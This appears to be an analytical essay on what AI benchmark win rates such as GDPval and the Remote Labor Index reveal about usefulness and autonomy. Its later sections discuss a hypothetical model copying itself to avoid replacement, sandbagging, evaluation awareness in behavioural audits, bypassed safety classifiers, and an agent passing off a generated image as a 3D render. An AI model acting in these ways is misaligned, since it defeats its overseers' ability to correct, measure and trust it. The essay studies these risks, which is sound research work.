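A test with a fixed standard can show more directly than a win rate can whether work is good enough. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) gave models 70 requests about spreadsheets and data files, and passed an answer only if it met every criterion in an expert's rubric. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%. In one task about rental contracts, another model left out three tenancies that qualified only through a break clause recorded on a separate tab. A tidy list without those three might well beat a messier but complete one in a quick comparison, even though a landlord who relied on the tidy list would miss them.

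These pass rates probably understate how well models do on ordinary spreadsheets, because each task's author started from a workflow where models had failed. A busy professional might also overlook a separate tab.

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) reports that AI agents automated less than 3% of its 240 complete freelance projects, at about the time Claude Opus 4.1 was winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons on GDPval. Agents have improved a great deal since, but the contrast shows how much a result depends on the work tested and the standard used to judge it.

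### How bad were GPT-5's losses?

Patwardhan and colleagues looked at margins in one case. They took a sample of GPT-5's losses and asked other experts from the same occupations how serious the failures were. "Bad" meant unfit for use, and "catastrophic" meant harmful or dangerously wrong, such as insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, the results also give a rough estimate for all its work:

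| Reviewers' verdict | Share of losses | Share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the professional's work after all | 23% | 14% |
| Acceptable but weaker | 48% | 29% |
| Bad | 26% | 16% |
| Catastrophic | 3% | 2% |

So GPT-5's work may have been usable about 82% of the time, more than twice its wins-or-ties rate. That estimate counts every win or tie as usable, but the reviewers saw only losses and didn't check the rest. A winning memo can still contain a dangerous mistake if the professional's memo was worse or the grader missed the mistake.

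The catastrophic share is also hard to interpret because nobody rated the professionals' deliverables on the same scale. GPT-5's 2% could be higher or lower than theirs. The reviewers also seem to have known that the original grader preferred the professional's work, since one of their four options was to disagree with that grader. This may have made them harsher on the model.

### What do grading mistakes do to a win rate?

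Some of those losses were probably grading mistakes, which pull a win rate towards 50%. Suppose one deliverable in every pair is truly better, there are no ties, and each grader picks the wrong one 17% of the time. Two graders would then agree 72% of the time, close to the 70.8% agreement among GDPval's experts.

Now suppose the model's work is truly better on 80% of tasks. It wins most of those, plus a few that it should have lost:

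0.80 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.17 = 0.70

A true win rate of 80% therefore appears as 70%, one of 20% appears as 30%, and one of 100% appears as 83%.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't help if each one counts separately, because mistakes remove more deserved wins than they add undeserved ones. Taking the majority verdict of three graders would raise the 70% only to 75%.

The same assumptions put GPT-5's true rate at 33%, instead of the 39.0% it scored. Only about 9% of its recorded losses would then be mistakes. Reviewers would correctly overturn most of those, but they would also wrongly overturn 17% of the losses that were recorded correctly, so they would favour GPT-5 in 23% of reviews, as Patwardhan and colleagues found. If the assumptions hold, about two-thirds of the reviews that favoured GPT-5 were wrong.

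Graders can't have the same error rate for every model, though. If they were wrong 17% of the time, a model whose work was always worse would still score 17%, but GPT-4o scored 12.5%. A model whose work was always better would score 83%, but GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, although that score includes ties. Graders presumably make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is much better. Their mistakes do pull scores towards 50%, but by different amounts for different models, so a single error rate isn't suitable for correcting all the published scores.

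### Is there always a true winner?

The calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake, but two experts with different tastes can both be right about what would work for their own clients.

Suppose that on 80% of tasks, 83% of qualified experts prefer the model's work, and on the other 20% only 17% do. Every expert has good reasons and makes no mistakes. The model again wins 70% of comparisons and two graders again agree 72% of the time, so the verdicts look the same as the error-prone graders' verdicts. But this time 70% is the correct answer to the practical question of how often a randomly chosen expert would prefer the model's work.

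Researchers could tell the two cases apart by showing graders each other's reasons and letting them reconsider. A grader who had missed a wrong total would probably change their choice, while one who wanted a shorter presentation would not. GDPval's disagreements are probably a mix of both, so the true win rate in the error calculation is best treated as an upper limit for strong models.

### When does using a model save time?

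An employer may care less about which deliverable is better than about how long it takes to get a usable one. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this for a professional who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task again by hand if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

Here w is the chance that the model's work is good enough, which they took to be its GDPval score. A professional needed 404 minutes per task on average and a review took 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, or about 4.5 minutes per task, and its w was 39%:

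4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The professional saves 44 minutes, for a speed-up of 404 / 360, or 1.12. To break even, the time saved on successful tasks must equal the time spent on the model and the review:

w × 404 = 4.5 + 109, so w = 28%

The researchers also considered a professional who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. These were their estimates, where a figure below 1 means that using the model takes longer than working alone:

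| Model | Wins or ties | Speed-up with no review | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Review time is the main limit on further gains. With the same times, a model that succeeded on 70.9% of tasks would give a speed-up of 1.75 times, and a model that never failed would give a speed-up of only 3.6 times, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking each piece of work.

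The result also depends on the estimate of human time. With the paper's other average for these tasks, 9.5 hours, the break-even rate falls to 20% and GPT-5's speed-up rises to 1.24.

### Why the average can mislead

The figures for repeated attempts assume that every new attempt has the same 39% chance of success, whatever happened before. In practice, a model that can't read a certain kind of drawing will probably fail again on the next attempt. Suppose, at the other extreme, that the model always succeeds on 39% of tasks and always fails on the rest:

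| Attempts before the professional takes over | Speed-up if each has a 39% chance | Speed-up if the same tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 1.39 | Most tasks never finish |

Both cases have the same average win rate, but trying again saves time in one and wastes it in the other. Real work falls between them. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would normally improve the prompt after a failure and get quicker at reviewing, which would make later attempts more worthwhile.

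Even a single attempt may save less time than the averages suggest, because models fail more often on long tasks. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and half take 708, and the model succeeds on 58% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but redoing the failures now takes 304 minutes per task instead of 246. With the same review time, the speed-up falls from 1.12 to 0.97, so the professional would be slightly faster without the model.

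But variation is useful to someone who can predict it. If a model always succeeds on 39% of tasks, and the professional knows which ones and does the rest alone, the speed-up rises to 1.39. File type gives some guidance. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text and 48% on slides. The break-even rate at average task lengths is 28%, so a professional might have saved time by using Claude for slides and writing the plain text alone.

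### What else does the cost model leave out?

In the model, a professional throws away every losing deliverable, although reviewers judged most of GPT-5's losses acceptable or better. If the professional redid only the work reviewers called bad or catastrophic, the speed-up would be about 2.2. If every loss needed repairs that took half as long as starting again, the speed-up would be 1.7. For many jobs these figures are more realistic than 1.12, since people rarely discard a good report just because a better one was possible.

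A win rate also leaves out the time spent writing the brief, which makes the model look more useful than it is. GDPval's briefs are unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to an average of 42% of their original length. If explaining a task to GPT-5 takes 44 minutes longer than starting to do it yourself, using the model no longer saves time.

A professional who asks a model for a report also has no other professional's version to compare it with, so they have to notice a missing section unaided. GDPval's graders could notice one because the other report included it. The 109-minute review time may still be too high for someone who already knows the files, but a faster review could miss more.

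The most serious omission is the cost of a catastrophic mistake, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. By their estimates, one attempt with GPT-5 cuts the cost of an average task from $361 to about $307, a saving of $54. If 1.8% of its work is catastrophic and reviewers miss one such case in ten, a catastrophic mistake gets through about once in 550 tasks. The savings on those tasks total about $30,000, and a wrong diagnosis or fraudulent advice could easily cost more than that. A fair comparison would subtract the cost of the professionals' own catastrophic mistakes, which nobody measured.

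### Do better scores lead to more use?

If GDPval measures something useful, people should use a new model more for the kinds of work where its score rises most. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), a December study by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, tested this on users of ChatGPT's business plans.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the average active user's weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable reasoning models grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November. Requests to all models grew 1.4-fold, so the share going to the most capable models rose about 2.5-fold. Mokski and Sarkar compared 19 types of department and found that the most capable models' share of use tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, with a correlation of 0.34.

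That correlation is weak evidence of a link between GDPval gains and growth. Differences in GDPval gains would account for only about 12% of the variation in growth. With 19 departments, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, which includes zero. It would take about 34 departments for the interval around the same correlation to exclude zero. But errors in the GDPval scores for each kind of work would hide part of any real relationship, so the true correlation could be stronger.

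Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that better scores caused the extra use. Departments that are quick to try new models may also do the kind of work on which OpenAI's models improved most. More use also doesn't always mean better results, since an employee who gets a poor answer may send three more requests to fix it. Mokski and Sarkar conclude that benchmarks may help forecast use but don't account for everything that influences it.

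Firms with access to the same models also differ widely in how much they use them. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the 10% of firms that use AI most generate 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used its agent Codex, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. A model's win rate is the same for every customer, so it can't explain these differences.

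A model's usefulness also depends on its price and the type of work. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which draws on usage data from Microsoft Azure and the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that no single model dominates across uses and that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of comparable intelligence. A company with thousands of simple documents to process may sensibly choose a cheaper model that would lose most comparisons on GDPval.

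### What happens in workplaces?

Much of the data on how people use the models comes from OpenAI, which sells them. Independent productivity studies offer a better check on usefulness, though they don't test GDPval scores directly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Benchmark Tests AI Productivity as CFOs Demand ROI* cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study in which access to generative AI raised customer service agents' productivity by 14% on average, and by 34% for junior staff. The study measured real work, but with much older models, and GDPval doesn't test live conversations with customers.

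*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) addresses more directly whether better models save more time. In experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a 6.3% reduction in the time people took. If that pattern continued, a hundredfold increase would save about 12%. These figures leave out the effect of better algorithms and training data, so a new generation of models could save more. Still, large improvements in models may bring much smaller time savings for the people who use them.

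In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) simulated workers doing their tasks with a chatbot and estimated the time saved at each step. They estimated that in 47% of US occupations, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks. But people made little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings.

Workers may be slow to adopt something useful, or the simulations may be too optimistic. An AI model played the workers, so they didn't have to find a missing file or persuade a manager to accept the result. Wan and colleagues also built automated comparisons that predicted GDPval's scores for different occupations, so two benchmarks can agree even when neither matches what people do at work.

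Apart from limits inherent to chatbots, such as being unable to do physical work, the main barriers they identified were privacy and proprietary systems. GDPval excludes tasks that need personal data or proprietary software, so a model's win rate can rise without the model becoming easier to use where those barriers apply.

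## What do win rates imply about autonomy?

An employee who reviews a model's report and decides what to do with it is still in charge, however good the report is. Control becomes harder to keep when people stop choosing the tasks, checking the work or deciding what happens next. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system acting against their wishes. People who discuss this risk usually assume that such a system could choose its own subgoals, find information nobody gave it, recover from errors and act for long periods unchecked.

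In GDPval's stage-plot task, the brief asks for a stage plot and describes the drummer's wedge (a floor monitor), and the test ends when the model hands in the PDF. Suppose the touring band's manager instead gave an AI system an email account and told it only to get everything ready for Friday's show. The system would have to work out that the venue needs a stage plot, and find out that the drummer sings and wants a wedge. If the venue replied that its sound desk had too few inputs, the system would have to change the plan. It would also have to keep working for days without supervision.

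### Why quality still matters

Even so, a high win rate is relevant to the risk, because people hand over more work and check it less when they trust the result. GDPval's tasks take a professional seven hours on average, so a model that does them as well as a professional could do most of a day's work between checks.

Better work also makes checking look like poor value. A reviewer who spends 109 minutes on each deliverable, the average in GDPval, would find one of GPT-5's losses about every three hours. With GPT-5.5, which won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons, the reviewer would find one about every 12 hours. An employer might well decide to stop paying for those reviews, even if some of the remaining failures are serious.

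The tasks also require some independence. A model has to decide which files to open, what to calculate and in what order to build the deliverable, so a model that beats professionals at this work must have some ability to plan. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to inspect the pages it had produced, it found and fixed some of its formatting faults, which is a modest form of error recovery.

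Parity with professionals means that poor quality is no longer an obstacle to delegating the work, but other obstacles remain. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and similar tests to go along with real usefulness. But they describe the tasks as well defined and relatively self-contained, and conclude that high scores wouldn't imply the automation of whole digital professions.

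### Are seven-hour tasks a seven-hour time horizon?

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a set success rate, often 50%. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, is known for this measure. Testers give a model tasks of many lengths, mark each attempt as a success or failure, and fit a curve such as:

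P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is eight hours and β is 1. The model completes 50% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks. For a 99% chance of success, the task would have to take a person less than five minutes. A model with a long 50% horizon can therefore have a very short horizon at the reliability that unsupervised work may need.

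GDPval's seven-hour average is not a horizon of this kind. Suppose half the tasks take two hours and half take 12, for an average of seven, and a model wins 80% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones. Its overall win rate is 50%, but the curve puts its horizon at 4.9 hours. Success in a time-horizon test also usually means meeting a fixed standard, while in GDPval it means doing better than one professional's attempt.

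Time horizons also have a weakness, since they rely on the assumption that work taking people longer is harder for AI. GDPval results fit that assumption, as win rates fell when tasks got longer. The assumption doesn't fit results from the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), a set of freelance projects from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success rates on the RLI stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional needed. Models still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

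Both measures count the hours a person would need, and a model may be much faster. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per GDPval task. A win on a "seven-hour" task therefore shows that the system could work alone for minutes, and gives little evidence about whether it would stay on task for days.

Better evidence of long independent work comes from projects that last that long. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) says the system had roughly 1,000 agents. This is far beyond anything in GDPval, but a proof checker immediately rejects invalid steps, so errors can't accumulate unnoticed, while a business plan has no comparable check for wrong assumptions.

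### What happens when the brief is shorter?

Patwardhan and colleagues tested whether a model could find missing information. They cut GDPval's briefs to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. The win rates from this experiment aren't comparable with the 39.0% in the main results because the researchers used an earlier version of the public tasks.

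The drop is hard to interpret without a human comparison. A professional who received only the short brief might have done worse too, because nobody can guess that a client wants landscape pages. GPT-5 also couldn't ask questions, as most people would. A fairer test would give GPT-5 and professionals the same short brief and let both ask the client for details.

Some of the missing details also matter more than others for loss of control. A system pursuing its own goal doesn't have to work out a client's wishes, so failing to guess a preferred format would hardly hinder it, but failing to find the right figure in a folder of files would. The experiment removed both kinds of detail together, so its result can't show which was the main problem.

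Graders called 8% of GDPval's public tasks underspecified and 3% overspecified. They found the instructions in the other 89% about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. This is evidence that GDPval is a realistic test of carrying out requests, but it leaves out the work that comes before a clear request, such as realising that a client needs a budget forecast and finding out which costs to include.

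### How do rare failures add up?

A win rate averages over tasks, so it can hide rare failures that become more dangerous when nobody checks the work. By the earlier estimate, catastrophic losses made up at most about 1.8% of GPT-5's comparisons. If every task carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such failure in 50 tasks would be:

1 − (1 − 0.018)^50 = 0.60

This 60% is an illustration, not a measured failure rate. It is based on a rough figure for one 2025 model, and that figure excludes any catastrophic mistakes in the model's wins. But the same arithmetic applies to better models. If the per-task rate were a tenth as high, the chance of at least one catastrophic mistake would be 9% over 50 tasks and 59% over 500. People who responded to the improvement by handing over ten times as much work would therefore face about the same risk as before.

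The chance that a user sees a catastrophic failure depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose one user in ten does a kind of work on which the model fails catastrophically 18% of the time, and the other nine never see such a failure. The average is still 1.8% per task, but only about 10% of users would have a failure within 50 tasks, and they would have about nine each. Only testing the model on a user's own work can show which group that user is in.

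Ordinary mistakes also spread when one piece of work depends on another. Suppose a project needs ten deliverables, each built on the last, and each is usable 82% of the time, roughly the earlier estimate for GPT-5. If nobody repairs anything, all ten will be usable 14% of the time. This rises to 39% if the system later notices and fixes half of its faulty deliverables, and to 83% if it fixes nine in ten. Systems with these three repair rates could have the same GDPval score, because the test ends after one deliverable.

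The Center for AI Safety found that agents working on freelance projects tended to overrate their own work. It added a second agent to act as a demanding client. This agent opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision. The results improved, so some of this weakness can be fixed without a better model.

But a critic can only send back mistakes it detects. The Center also built an AI judge to decide whether a client would accept each project, and set its threshold using older models' results. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if it accepted every project that people did, about two-thirds of its acceptances were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed,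 which a reviewer could only discover by opening the 3D file.

### Why do other tests give much lower scores?

In the RLI, as in GDPval, people compare an AI system's work with a professional's. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the site Upwork and include 3D models, animations, audio, architecture and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, evaluators ask whether the work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Three OpenAI models have scores on both tests:

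| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | Remote Labor Index, projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Differences in scoring explain little of this gap. Both tests count work that equals the professional's as a success, but the RLI takes the majority verdict of three evaluators, while GDPval counts each grader's verdict separately. If graders are wrong 17% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, a model whose work is always worse than the professional's would score 17% with separate verdicts and about 8% with majority verdicts. This difference of 9 points is small compared with the 79-point gap for GPT-5.5.

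The kind of work probably matters more than its length. The median RLI project took a professional 11.5 hours, compared with five for GDPval's public tasks, but models did no worse on the longer projects. In RLI, an agent has to judge how an animation moves or whether a house looks the same from two angles, often in software designed for a mouse. When Scale Labs examined failed projects, 45.6% had poor-quality work, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had file or technical problems.

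Limited access to tools explains some of the early failures, but it is hard to say how many. When the *Remote Labor Index* came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240, with a budget of $30 per project. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours, a budget of $150 and the critic agent. The testers changed both the models and the setup, so the increase doesn't show how much each contributed. GPT-5.5 had most of the same advantages, with a $50 budget, but completed only 6.3%, so for that model most of the gap remained despite better access to software.

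Scores have risen quickly since. Hinchcliffe reports, from Anthropic's published comparisons, that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of projects in November 2026, against about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. In GDPval-AA's pairwise ratings, however, Opus 5.5 was 36 points ahead of Fable 5.2. A narrow lead in pairwise ratings can therefore be a poor predictor of success on a different kind of work, such as completing whole projects.

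Even a perfect RLI score would leave much of autonomy untested. Each project comes with a brief and input files, and Scale Labs excluded work that needs direct contact with a client or long-term evaluation. Agents don't have to win clients, ask them to clarify the brief, or respond when they change their minds.

The research firm SemiAnalysis made GDPx harder by aiming for tasks that leading models usually fail. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and AI research. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that GDPval dates from before agents were common and is no longer an adequate test of leading models. When GDPx launched in early November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had 16.4%.

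Strict scoring and blocked requests account for some of that low score. Legal and finance tasks get no partial credit by default, and nearly every model scored zero in both fields at launch. Safety classifiers, which block requests that look dangerous, also stop some models from completing tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the effects of strict grading and blocked requests. If all 11 fields count equally and Opus 5.5 scored zero in the five affected fields, its average in the other six would be 12 × 11 / 6, or 22%. The model would still have failed most of the work in the unaffected fields, so most of the distance from a high GDPval score must come from the difficulty of the tasks. But 12% doesn't show that Opus is far below professionals, because GDPx measures success on the task, not how often the model's work beats a person's.

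AA-Briefcase comes closer to a long job. Its 91 tasks belong to four projects that each last several weeks, with thousands of input files. Some requirements are scattered across those files, so it tests whether a model can find information that the instructions leave out. But Artificial Analysis runs each task separately, without the model's earlier submissions. If a model gets a market-share figure wrong in week one, it doesn't have to build on that figure in week four, or notice and correct the mistake.

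AA-Briefcase gives a relative rating, so it has no success rate to compare with GDPval's. Its results do show that the ranking of models can depend on what is scored. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Opus 5.5 scored 1,800 points to Fable 5.2's 1,785, although Fable met more of the written requirements. Someone who wants to leave an agent to work alone on a project would probably care more about whether it meets the requirements than about which report looks better.

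An agent can earn most of the points on a rubric and still need a colleague to finish the work. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the model has to gather the context itself. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the rubric. Epoch tested six models a month later, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them, including the two in its title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

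### Would the system try?

Loss of control also depends on inclination, meaning what a system would try to do if it had the chance. Suppose two models each win 85% of their comparisons with professionals, but one stops when its operator tells it to, while the other copies itself to another computer when it learns that the operator plans to replace it. The two could still write identical legal memos. GDPval gives a model no reason or opportunity to disobey, so its results can't show this difference.

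GPT-5.5 presented its bathroom picture as something it wasn't, but this isn't clear evidence of inclination. The model may have used the image generator only because it couldn't produce a good render, without aiming to mislead the client. Records of what the agent did across many projects would be better evidence than one finished file.

Developers use behavioural audits to study a model's inclinations, putting it in simulated situations and examining what it does. However, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards for vetted users. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Opus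 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. If cheema is right, good behaviour in an audit is uncertain evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### What do developers treat as evidence?

Developers mostly publish comparisons of professional work to show customers what a model can do. According to Kan and colleagues, GDPval and its derivatives are still the most popular general-purpose benchmarks in announcements of major models. Anthropic's launch comparisons for Fable 5.2 included AA-Briefcase and the RLI.

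Anthropic's risk assessments emphasise evidence other than win rates. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from automated AI research as low. According to the summary, this is because the model remained well below the company's own researchers and engineers, and its effect on the speed of internal research was in line with existing trends. METR's outside tests were consistent with this. The comparison with researchers and engineers concerns their whole job, and a set of finished deliverables would cover only part of it.

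Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) deals more directly with systems acting against people's wishes. Its argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and others concern how likely misalignment is and whether safeguards would limit the harm. None of the eight compares a model's work with a professional's. A win rate could at most help establish how capable a model is in general, which is not relevant to most of the argument.

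This kind of assessment depends heavily on judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by overall impression whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of its decisions are good but disputes the one on automated research for Mythos 5.2. His reason is that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models.

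A research speed-up also measures autonomy only indirectly, since people may still decide every step. But it covers months of real work, including the false starts and missing information that GDPval leaves out. Win rates would be more useful as an early warning. The 32-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, for example, would have been a good reason to run slower, more direct tests of what the new model could do alone.

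### Can low scores reassure anyone?

Even if a high win rate doesn't establish autonomy, a system that does poorly on a harder test, such as finishing freelance projects, could still be capable of escaping human control. Many of those projects need skills that have little to do with that risk. An agent that makes clumsy animations may still be very good at writing software or finding security flaws.

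Safeguards can also make a system look weaker than it is. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more restrictions, and its classifiers lower its GDPx score. That score therefore understates what the model could do if someone removed or bypassed the classifiers. A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's risk report covers this possibility too.

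Averages hide rare successes as well as rare failures. Suppose an agent has a 12% chance of completing a difficult task, and nobody stops it from trying again. If its attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. An employer who needs the task done correctly the first time would call this agent unreliable, but for someone trying to contain it, the number of attempts it gets may matter more than its chance of success on each one.

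Low scores can also go out of date quickly. In October 2025 the best agent on the RLI completed six of the 240 projects, and 13 months later the best agent completed about 99.
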